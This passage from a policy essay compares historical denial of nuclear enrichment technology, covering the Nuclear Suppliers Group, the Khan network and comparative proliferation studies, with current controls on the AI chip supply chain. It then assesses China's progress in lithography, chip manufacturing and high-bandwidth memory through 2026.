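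Each government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group decides on export applications under its own law, and nobody checks whether members apply the group's rules correctly (Reitmann, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). The guidelines are not legally binding. The group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) require unanimous consent for any change, so any member can block one, as France could in 1975.

### Khan's customers

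From 1987 Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to other states, including Iran, Libya and North Korea, using the suppliers who had equipped Pakistan. Their middlemen and workshops were in Germany, Switzerland, Britain, Turkey, South Africa and Dubai, among other places, and a factory in Malaysia made parts to order. Several of these countries belonged to the NSG or joined it during the sales.

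Iran had invested in a French-led enrichment company before its 1979 revolution, but received no enriched uranium from it afterwards. In the 1990s the United States persuaded Russia not to sell Iran a centrifuge plant and China not to finish a plant to turn uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Iran built the gas plant itself, using Chinese drawings, and got centrifuge technology from Khan's network, buying drawings and second-hand parts in 1987 and again in the mid-1990s.

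Iran did not enrich uranium to the level of reactor fuel until April 2006, nineteen years after its first purchase. Pakistan had built working centrifuges in about three years with much the same basic design. Stricter export controls may explain part of the difference, since Iran did most of its buying when suppliers were more alert. But Pakistan also had Khan, who had seen a Urenco plant at work, while Iran had poor-quality second-hand parts. Hymans attributes Iran's slow progress largely to bad management. Iran also suspended most of the work between 2003 and 2005 during talks with Britain, France and Germany. No one has convincingly separated these causes.

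Once Iran could make its own centrifuges, export controls could limit their number and quality but couldn't take them away. UN sanctions from 2006 made it harder to buy materials for better centrifuges, but Iran still enriched uranium to 60 per cent in 2021. Other governments turned to sabotage, then to a 2015 deal that limited enrichment in return for sanctions relief, and then to force. The United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites in June 2025 and was at war with Iran in 2026. WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation that follows the NPT, reports that the United States told that year's NPT review conference it had acted to protect the American people.

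Libya had wanted a bomb since around 1970. Belgium refused to sell it a uranium-processing plant in the 1980s after the United States objected, and a decade of work on centrifuges with a German engineer produced no working machine. In 1997 Libya turned to Khan, and it later ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges. In October 2003 the United States, Britain, Germany and Italy stopped a German ship carrying thousands of these parts. Libya, already in secret talks with Washington and London, gave up the programme that December without having enriched any uranium.

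Denial only partly explains Libya's failure. Khan offered Libya nearly everything that suppliers had refused it, but after six years most of the parts it had received were still in boxes. Braut-Hegghammer blames the state that Muammar Gaddafi had built, which had few qualified engineers and hardly any institutions able to run a large technical project. Denial probably worked better against Libya than against Brazil because Libya could make so little for itself.

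### From India's exception to 2026

Khan confessed on television in February 2004. That year the suppliers added a "catch-all" rule, which lets a government stop the export of unlisted goods that may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

Four years later the group loosened its rules for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. India still had nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT, but the United States wanted to sell it reactors and asked the other members to exempt it from full-scope safeguards. They agreed in September 2008, after 34 years of restrictions. India kept its weapons, but in return for the exemption it promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian plants to inspection and continue its halt on testing.

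Even before that, members had found ways around the 1992 rule. Russia supplied India with fuel and equipment under exceptions for old contracts and for reactor safety, and China used the exception for old contracts to sell reactors to Pakistan. Other members objected, but the group could not overrule them.

In 2011 the suppliers replaced their general promise of restraint on enrichment and reprocessing with specific conditions, and the IAEA published the revised guidelines that July as *INFCIRC/254/Rev.10/Part 1* (2011). A buyer must belong to the NPT, comply with it, and have effective export controls. It must also either accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, or take part in a regional inspection system. The regional option suits Argentina and Brazil. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful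 Uses*, report that Brazil considers the protocol an unfair burden while the nuclear powers do so little to disarm.

Under the same conditions, a supplier should try to deliver centrifuges without revealing how to make them, so that the buyer can run a plant but not copy it. This keeps the buyer dependent on the supplier, as remote access to chips does. But by 2011, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could all make centrifuges without Urenco.

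Tropepi (2026), speaking for Argentina as chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, told the NPT conference in May that members had reviewed enrichment technology in 2024 and left the rule on new methods unchanged (*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*). The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) reported at the same conference that the IAEA had published its latest control lists on 21 April.

Members cooperate less than this routine suggests. Reitmann writes that they share less information about refused exports and suspicious buyers because several now regard each other as rivals. China belongs to the group but has sponsored UN resolutions that developing countries use to criticise export controls. Members still can't agree on whether to admit India or Pakistan. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's review of 2025, finds that the war in Ukraine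 still disrupts the export control groups' work. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, Russia vetoed several additions to the control list, and a growing number of states adopted those controls on their own.

### How small an enrichment plant can be

A plant that can enrich enough uranium for one simple bomb a year needs only about a twentieth of the capacity required to fuel a large power reactor. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Starting from natural uranium, producing enough weapons-grade uranium for the bomb takes about 5,000 SWU, while enriching a year's fuel for the reactor takes more than 100,000 SWU.

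The number of centrifuges needed for a bomb depends on their quality. Iran's first model, descended from the machine that Khan copied, produces about one SWU a year, so one bomb a year would take around 5,000 of them. The 2015 deal let Iran run 5,060, and the Obama administration estimated that Iran, starting with a small stock of low-enriched uranium, would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb. About 1,000 better centrifuges would be enough. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall that its engineers said held 2,000 centrifuges. Hecker estimated that it could produce up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs.

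Such a plant would not take up much space. Iran planned to put about 50,000 centrifuges in two underground halls at Natanz, totalling roughly 50,000 square metres. At the same spacing, a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year would cover between 1,000 and 5,000 square metres, less than a football pitch.

The plant would also use little power. Modern centrifuges need about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so the whole plant would draw about 30 kilowatts on average, as much as a few dozen American houses. With older machines it might draw 100 kilowatts. Gaseous diffusion takes around fifty times more electricity for the same work.

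Because such a small plant was enough, suppliers had to stop small orders for ordinary-looking parts from companies in many countries. A state with competent engineers could also make many of the parts itself, as Brazil did. The early attempt to buy up the world's uranium had faced a similar problem, since a few bombs need only a small share of the ore that a power industry uses.

Frontier AI needs a far larger plant than a simple uranium bomb does, and the requirement grows with each generation of models, while the enrichment needed for such a bomb has hardly changed since 1945. A state with 5,000 basic centrifuges can keep making bombs for decades, even if its rivals build better machines, but a state with a small chip industry would have to keep enlarging and improving it to stay near the frontier. This is a reason to expect denial to last longer for chips than it did for centrifuges,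 though only at the frontier, because older models get easier to match as algorithms improve.

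## What comparative studies say about denying nuclear supplies

Nobody can know how fast Pakistan's or Iran's nuclear programme would have advanced with willing suppliers, so several scholars have compared many programmes. Fewer states acquired nuclear weapons after the mid-1970s than before. Some scholars attribute this to a cartel of suppliers, and others to the threat of American sanctions or to bad management in the states that were still trying. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, doubts that technology controls can still hold states back.

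### Building a centrifuge without help

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) asked whether a state needs foreign help, or goods that exporters can control, to build a centrifuge. He compared programmes in twenty countries and drew on declassified American and British government studies. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge alone.

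Kemp reports in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) that seventeen of the twenty countries began with small, simple machines that export rules hardly affect. Fourteen made them good enough for weapons work without foreign assistance (Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives thirteen). Programmes with known dates took 25 months on average, give or take 11, to get a machine ready for mass production.

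The early American and British centrifuge teams never had more than 15 technical staff, and each took about 15 months. The British ran their first centrifuges on hi-fi amplifiers instead of the special power supplies that exporters now control, and hired milkmen to make parts. Australia was slowest, at almost six years, but its team never had more than six people. Kemp uses a price that a German firm quoted around 1959 to estimate that enough simple centrifuges for one bomb a year would cost under $10 million in 2012 dollars, not counting the building and pipework.

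Western governments classified their centrifuge research too late. Between 1958 and 1960 the US government published reports by Gernot Zippe, an engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner of war. The US then persuaded Western governments to classify their research, but most later centrifuge programmes started from Zippe's reports.

A government can block sales of ordinary metal and machine tools only if it knows what the buyer wants them for, and centrifuge plants are easy to hide. The Soviet Union opened its first plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it from the Russians some 34 years later. Kemp thinks A. Q. Khan's customers were easier to find because intelligence services were watching Khan. If so, closing the black market could push states towards more secret ways of getting centrifuges.

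There are reasons to discount Kemp's numbers somewhat. His twenty countries all succeeded, so the average leaves out failures. Many were friendly industrial states, such as Japan and Sweden, that could buy ordinary materials openly. The 25 months also exclude the time needed to build a plant. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* takes the opposite view of the hardest cases. It argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on illicit purchases. Kemp answers that Pakistan and Iran had started before help arrived and would almost certainly have succeeded anyway. This is a guess about what would have happened without help, and it concerns the states that exporters most wanted to stop.

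### Whether foreign help spreads the bomb

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, found that foreign help made a large difference to whether states acquired nuclear weapons, which is evidence against the view that they can manage alone. He studied "sensitive" assistance, which roughly means help with bomb design, weapons-grade material or the plants that produce it. In data on all states from 1945 to 2000, recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, even after allowing for other influences such as industrial capacity. States above a certain level of industrial development were also more likely to acquire them.

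Kroenig argues that outside help aids a nuclear weapons program in four ways. The recipient gets working designs, learns from people who have run nuclear plants, saves money, and may finish before other states can apply pressure. Chinese technicians, for example, stayed in Pakistan until an enrichment plant was running. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant and gave it a weapon design. The Soviet Union and China both refused Egypt's requests for help, and Egypt never built a bomb.

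Of the nine states that acquired weapons in this period, only Israel, China and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance. With so few cases, the coding of each one matters. Wellerstein, a historian who reviewed Kroenig's later book, notes that its definition of sensitive assistance leaves out Britain's part in the Manhattan Project, although the United States essentially accepted that this would lead to a British bomb.

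The effect of assistance is also hard to isolate. Kroenig found in earlier research that governments tend to give sensitive help to states that share an enemy with them. A state with a powerful enemy already has a strong reason to want a bomb, so part of the apparent effect of assistance may come from that motive.

Fuhrmann made a broader claim about civilian aid. His *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* uses data on more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to study why states give such aid. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) then examined the consequences and found that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor made a state more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) debated this finding with him in *Correspondence*. One difficulty is that some agreements lead to few deliveries.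 Another is that a state already thinking about a bomb has good reason to sign.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that states with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Miller argues that this is because such programmes attract monitoring and give the state more to lose from sanctions. Both findings can be true, since Fuhrmann counted training and research agreements while Miller looked at energy programmes. But the policy implications differ, because Fuhrmann would have suppliers withhold more, whereas if Miller is right, a customer who keeps buying is easier to monitor and to threaten with sanctions.

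Kemp and Kroenig also disagree less than they first appear to. Kroenig's three recipients got plants, materials or bomb designs from governments, often with technicians to help. Kemp thinks Khan's incomplete drawings of a difficult machine probably slowed Pakistan down, but he accepts that experienced German engineers sped up the programmes in Iraq and South Africa. Refusing to send a working plant and the people who can run it therefore probably hinders a buyer more than refusing to send drawings.

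### Competing sellers and a cartel

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, asked why only ten states had ever acquired nuclear weapons. Her answer depends on whether suppliers act together, which makes it the closest nuclear counterpart to the claim about chips.

When many suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against each other. A buyer that invites four of ten possible sellers to bid has 210 combinations to choose from. Each seller fears losing the contract, so it cuts the price, offers a better plant or asks fewer questions about how the buyer will use it. Great powers, which Gheorghe calls "thwarters", can stop this by organising the sellers into a cartel with common rules. This is easiest when there is only one great power. With two or more, success depends on how bitter their rivalry is.

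To test this, Gheorghe identified who had supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using twenty archives and sources in eight languages. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union were too hostile to cooperate. Two more acquired them between 1975 and 1990, after the superpowers had set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1991 to 2014, when the United States was the only great power, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave them up.

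South Korea is her best example. In the early 1970s it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada, and American analysts thought it could have a bomb within ten years. The United States first offered it a share in a multinational reprocessing centre, but this gave Seoul another offer to bargain with. American officials then pressured the sellers. France agreed to withdraw in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. Washington also threatened to stop financing reactors it had already sold. Seoul began to back down in January 1976 and had given up by 1981.

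The Romanian case is less clear. For years Romania played Western suppliers off against each other, and in 1978, after the cartel had adopted its rules, a French company still sold it shielded chambers for extracting plutonium. Romanian scientists extracted plutonium in 1985. Gheorghe credits the cartel with ending the effort, but Romania changed course soon after the fall of its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, which could explain the change equally well.

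The broad pattern has weaknesses too. The United States and Britain, two of the seven early weapon states, did not acquire the bomb through purchases. Gheorghe counted sales of whole plants but left out sales of components, which is how Pakistan equipped itself. The full group of suppliers did not meet between 1978 and 1991, although its members kept applying the guidelines. Her evidence is therefore good on the market for complete plants but much weaker on the component trade, which caused the most trouble.

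Gheorghe expects the cartel to weaken as rivalry grows between the United States, China and Russia. She also assumes that the great powers share an interest in restraining smaller states, and does not examine a cartel aimed at a great power. CoCom is the better precedent for controls on chips for China because it was aimed at one.

### Sanctions and bad management

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied sanctions instead of supply controls. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions credible. Miller found that sanctions since then had failed to halt existing nuclear programmes but had deterred other states from starting them. A government that depends on American trade or protection can foresee the harm and decide not to start. The governments that proceed anyway are mostly those that sanctions hurt least, so the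 sanctions Washington imposes usually fail. The reviewers of Miller's later book in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9* found the evidence for this role of US sanctions convincing.

If chips work the same way, denying them would do more to discourage a country that has not yet decided to build frontier AI than to stop China, which decided long ago.

By Hymans's count, every dedicated weapons project launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. At least half of those launched since have failed for good, and most of the rest took far longer than expected, even though the technology had become easier to get. Hymans, who blamed Iraq's failure on its rulers' treatment of their scientists, argues that later projects more often belonged to rulers who interfered as Iraq's did.

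A review for the Carnegie Endowment (2013) compares Yugoslavia, whose generals never delivered the bomb that Tito ordered after India's test, with China, where a gifted manager helped produce one in about five years. But China is also one of the three countries Kroenig identifies as recipients of sensitive assistance. Its success could be due to good management, Soviet plants and training, or both, and the comparison with Yugoslavia can't separate their effects.

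Denial and mismanagement can also worsen each other's effects. A team that must hide its purchases and improvise substitutes needs better managers than one that can buy ready-made parts openly. Kemp thinks almost any state could master the technology, but he concedes that Libya and possibly Iraq lacked the institutions to run the research, and that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

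Gheorghe, Miller and Hymans all try to explain a slowdown in nuclear proliferation that began in the 1970s. The suppliers' cartel, the American sanctions laws, the turn to worse-run projects and the Non-Proliferation Treaty all date from around that decade. Ten weapon states are too few to separate the effects of so many causes statistically.

### Why successful denial is hard to see

A state that considers building a bomb but drops the idea when it sees that it could not get the equipment may leave only a few secret memos, whereas one that succeeds leaves test sites, defectors and books. Suppose twenty states are tempted and export controls deter fifteen of them. If four of the other five build a bomb, a historian who studies only active programmes will find that denial failed four times out of five, although it kept most of the tempted states from trying.

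Most states without a bomb never wanted one, so denial can't be credited for all of them. Kemp notes that most countries able to make centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of weapons, which he attributes largely to their ties with the United States and to international norms. To count a state as a success for denial, researchers need evidence that it wanted a bomb before suppliers refused it, and that evidence depends on governments opening their archives. Even the number of interested states is uncertain. Gheorghe's article lists twenty-four that sought a bomb or the ability to build one quickly, while the publisher's description of *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe's book on the same subject, gives more than thirty that sought the bomb.

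Gheorghe found twelve states interested in nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1980, and only one, Saudi Arabia, still trying to reach the nuclear threshold in 2014. The drop fits Miller's account of deterrence, but states may also have lost interest after the Cold War.

### What held for enrichment

Denying complete plants came closest to meeting the five conditions. A state that could not build its own enrichment or reprocessing plant had to buy one, few countries sold them, and from the mid-1970s those countries mostly refused. Denying parts and knowledge fell further short because they had too many sources, as Pakistan and Brazil had shown. A state also did not strictly need enrichment, since it could make a bomb from plutonium instead.

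According to Kemp's figures, most programmes took one to three years to develop a simple centrifuge, and making 5,000 of them might take another year. This suggests that refusing to sell the technology would delay a state with good engineers by perhaps two to four years, and by less if help would have saved only part of that work. A badly run state might be delayed by decades, or never finish.

Denying nuclear supplies seems to have prevented a bomb mainly where the buyer also needed the supplier for something else. South Korea, for example, wanted American reactors and relied on American troops. Denial delayed more independent states, and how much the delay helped depended on politics. Politics changed in Argentina and Brazil before either had a weapon, but Pakistan's reasons for wanting one grew.

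None of these studies tests the fifth condition, that the time gained exceeds the lead given up. The United States and the Soviet Union led the effort to deny enrichment technology to others while they kept building new nuclear weapons, so they gave up no lead to weigh against the time gained.

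## How concentrated the AI chip supply chain is, and how fast China is replacing it

Nuclear suppliers could keep complete enrichment plants from most buyers, but not the parts, because too many companies made them. In the AI chip industry, some of the most important parts and tools each come from only one to three companies. These companies are based in several countries, so the United States controls some steps itself and relies on other governments for the rest. China is replacing foreign suppliers quickly in some factory tools and slowly in lithography. Its leading AI chip designer, Huawei, will produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

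### Chip design and design software

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Google, Amazon and AMD, which are also American, design most of the others, so the US government has direct authority over chip design. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, up from 4.5 million in 2025.

Chinese companies can design AI chips too. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe 15 of them competing for manufacturing capacity at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Nvidia's software is harder to copy. Developers have used Nvidia's CUDA system to write programs for its chips since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came more than a decade later, and Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that developers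 find it unstable and poorly documented. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete the training, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

CANN may improve faster now, because Chinese labs that can't get enough Nvidia chips have to use it and will find its faults. According to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), Huawei wants its Ascend AI chips to be able to run every AI model.

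Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA have about three-quarters of the world market for chip design software. The first two are American, and Siemens EDA is German-owned but run from Oregon. A newcomer has to model each factory's process closely, which takes years of work with the factory. Even so, design software is one of the weaker chokepoints. Huawei has had no access to the American tools for years, but Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026) notes that it has still released several phone processors using Chinese design software.

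### How EUV lithography works

The finest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light:

*smallest line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor *k* depends on the factory's technique but cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm) and reach an aperture of 1.35 by putting a film of water between the lens and the silicon, a method called immersion lithography. Their limit is about 36 nm. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nm with an aperture of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nm.

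An EUV machine makes 13.5 nm light from molten tin, because no ordinary lamp or laser produces enough light at that wavelength. It fires about 50,000 droplets of tin a second through a vacuum. A laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a second, stronger pulse heats the tin to more than 200,000 degrees, so that it gives off EUV light.

Glass and air both absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten mirrors. A weak source would expose the silicon too slowly for a factory to make money, so engineers spent many years making it bright enough.

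Japanese researchers printed the first patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the mid-1980s. American national laboratories and a group of companies led by Intel developed the idea in the 1990s, and ASML delivered its first two prototypes to research centres in 2006. TSMC began mass-producing chips with EUV only in 2019. Huawei was the only customer for that first process, and it lost access to TSMC's factories the following year.

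ASML relies on suppliers that are also hard to replace. In Germany, Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the lasers, and ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, while Germany and the United States have authority over these suppliers.

ASML also dominates the older technology. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts ASML's share of immersion DUV machines at 98.7 per cent, or about 130 machines in a typical year. Japan's Nikon makes nearly all the rest.

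### Other factory tools

A chip factory also needs machines that deposit thin films, etch patterns into them and check the results. The largest makers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. New suppliers struggle to break in because their machines must work reliably alongside hundreds of others, and a factory that tests one risks spoiling expensive wafers.

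China has advanced furthest in these tools. Its factories bought 35 per cent of their equipment from Chinese companies in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. The share was above 40 per cent for etching and deposition but only 18 per cent for lithography, where most of the Chinese machines were for older chips or for packaging. The Chinese toolmaker Naura overtook KLA in 2025 to become the fifth largest in the world. Chinese factories that add capacity must now buy at least half the equipment for it at home, which guarantees Chinese toolmakers a market. But in March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura, the memory maker YMTC and the design-software company Empyrean called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

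### Factories, memory and packaging

TSMC had 75 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, followed by Samsung with 6 per cent and SMIC with 5 per cent. These shares include simple chips, so they understate TSMC's lead in advanced ones. But TSMC does have rivals at the most advanced level, as Intel and Samsung both had chips from 2 nm processes on the market before it did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Taiwan, South Korea and the United States therefore have most of the authority over the most advanced factories. A new one costs more than $20 billion, and its engineers need years of practice to raise the yield, the share of chips that work.

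Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts SK Hynix's share at 50 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33 per cent and that of the American company Micron at 18 per cent. HBM makers grind memory chips down to tens of micrometres, stack eight or more and connect them with thousands of vertical wires. One faulty layer can ruin the stack. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has 10 per cent of the market for DRAM, the ordinary memory used to build HBM, up from 4 per cent a year earlier.

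TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging that joins AI processors to their memory. This step is less of a chokepoint because foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to China for decades. China's JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have long experience with packaging, but less with the largest AI chips.

### Cloud computing

Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 60 per cent of the world cloud market in 2025, and most of the specialist companies that rent out AI chips are also American. A new competitor needs a lot of money and enough chips. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire found that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, mainly because the Chinese companies could not get the chips.

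The United States has much more control over cloud computing than over chipmaking. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) converted market shares into scores from 0 to 4. For cloud, the United States scored 3.1, its partners 0.0 and China 0.9. For chipmaking, the United States scored 0.7, its partners 2.5 and China 0.6. The chipmaking score covers tools, materials and factories but leaves out design, so it understates the American position. Still, the scores suggest that the United States could cut a rival off from most rented computing by itself but would need its partners' help to stop the rival from making chips.

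### How far American law reaches

The foreign direct product rule can cover TSMC's chips because the company's factories in Taiwan use American machines and its customers design the chips with American software. TSMC complies because it would struggle to run its factories without American machines, spare parts and technical support.

The rule is less useful against a foreign company that makes its product with little American technology. For example, factories etch deep channels through silicon to connect the layers of a stacked chip. Epoch AI notes that export controls cover Lam Research's machines for this step but not Tokyo Electron's, so a Chinese factory can buy the Japanese ones. To close that gap, Japan would have to restrict the machines itself, or the United States would have to find a legal way to do so.

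China controls chokepoints of its own, mainly in raw materials. Goujon and colleagues count it as the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical minerals, some of which chip and data centre companies need. No country, including the United States, could build a frontier data centre entirely from its own supplies.

### What SMIC can make without EUV

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes its most advanced chips with DUV machines from ASML. SMIC uses its newest process, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030, a processor for Huawei phones. Ahmad and Wagner took one apart and found about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N6 process, which uses some EUV and dates from 2020, fits about 108 million. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million.

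The finest wires on the Kirin chip repeat every 32.5 nm. A DUV machine can print 36 nm lines with 36 nm gaps, so its patterns repeat every 72 nm at best. To make finer patterns, SMIC coats both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving the coatings as two thinner lines. Doing this once would halve the spacing to 36 nm, which is still too wide, so SMIC does it twice. Each extra step adds cost and can misalign the pattern.

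The chip is also inefficient. Huawei's fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 per cent more work on 1 watt. The difference comes from both Huawei's designs and SMIC's manufacturing process.

AI chips are harder to make with this process than phone chips because they are much larger. If defects land at random, the share of working chips falls exponentially with area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only about 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work, since 0.7 to the power of 800/137 is 0.12. Huawei has responded by using smaller pieces of silicon. Its leading AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. On the same assumptions, this would roughly double the yield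 of each piece, from 18 to 35 per cent.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that low yields would make SMIC's N+3 process unsuitable for data center AI chips. That seems too strong, because Epoch AI reports that Huawei was already mass-producing one version of the Ascend 950 that quarter and identifies N+3 as the chip's process. Yields may still be poor, but neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes them. Blablová and Rahman cite 2025 reports that put SMIC's 7 nm yield below 50 per cent, against 90 per cent at TSMC. Low yields make each chip more expensive, but a government can decide to pay, as Stalin's government did for uranium from low-grade ore.

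TSMC also has over 11 times as much capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nm as SMIC and Huawei have at 7 nm, according to Goujon and colleagues. This somewhat overstates the gap for AI, because TSMC's factories also make phone and computer chips for most of the world, while China uses nearly all its 7 nm capacity for Huawei phones and AI chips. Goujon and colleagues expect China's output of AI processors to rise substantially over the next few years. SMIC is also licensing its newest processes to another chipmaker, Hua Hong, on the government's orders, so a ban on SMIC alone would have less effect than before.

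### China's own lithography machines

China's government named lithography a strategic technology in a 2006 plan. Twenty years later, Chinese companies have begun making immersion DUV machines in small numbers. Tom's Hardware reports that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, planned about five for 2026 and 20 for 2027. The first five are for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT to test, not for volume production.

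An earlier machine from one of the teams that now form Aishengna resembled an ASML model from 2008. Aishengna has not publicly shown its own machine or said how fast it works. Many of the machine's parts come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited production this year, so Japan could probably slow the programme further. Meanwhile, SMIC depends on the ASML machines it already owns.

China is further from replacing EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year, which could generate EUV light but had not yet printed a chip. More than 3,000 researchers were working on the programme, and Huawei was coordinating it. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

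The light source is one of the main obstacles. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, while the sources in ASML's production machines deliver about 600. Another team, led by a former ASML engineer, converts 3.4 per cent of its laser's energy into EUV light and would need about 5.5 per cent for a commercial machine. The mirrors must also be extremely accurate, and the whole machine must run day and night.

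It took 13 years to get from ASML's first delivered prototypes to mass-produced chips. At that pace, the Shenzhen machine would be ready around 2038. China will probably be faster, since its engineers know that the method works and some of them learned it at ASML. But even if the machine makes its first working chip in 2028 or 2030, factories may not be able to use it by then.

Chinese announcements about lithography have often been exaggerated. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that local governments and companies compete for Beijing's money, so they have good reason to overstate their results. Its example is a machine from Hangzhou that draws circuits with an electron beam. Chinese media presented it as a way around ASML, but it draws point by point, which is much too slow to mass-produce chips. The Shenzhen prototype is a little more credible because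 the government kept it secret.

### Stacking chips

Huawei also plans to get around its lack of EUV by stacking two or more layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. Caixin's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that its best chips will match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

Ahmad and Wagner object that Huawei adds up the transistors in all the layers and divides by the area of one layer. Other companies also stack chips, and an AMD chip due in 2026 reaches 460 million transistors per square millimetre when counted the same way, against 295 million by their measure for Huawei's chips in 2031. Stacking also doesn't shrink each transistor or reduce its power use, and the layers trap heat.

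According to Epoch AI, Huawei will use stacking first in phone chips and only from 2030 in AI chips. Phone chips are easier to stack because they are smaller and produce less heat. In Epoch's yield example, half of the stacks of two phone chips would work, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of the stacks of two full-sized AI chips. Nvidia expects to ship stacked AI chips made with a much denser process in 2028.

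Stacking does suit China in one respect, because most of the machines for bonding the layers together are free of export controls. The leading suppliers include Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. But the controls cover some of the tools Huawei would need to stack three or more layers, which its 2031 target probably requires.

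Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, told The Daily Upside about that target, "We shouldn’t believe it until we see it."

### The memory shortage and Huawei's output

Huawei is currently limited more by memory than by processors. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the company's bottleneck in September 2025. Chinese companies had stockpiled 13 million stacks of HBM, 11.4 million of them from Samsung, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026.

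Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. About 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, and another 510,000 will use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled in. The remaining 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory that CXMT can make in quantity. Huawei recommends these chips for processing a user's prompt, because that requires less memory speed than generating the answer.

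Epoch compares total output by converting each chip into the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei's chips for 2026 are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces a little under 4 per cent as much computing power. It makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

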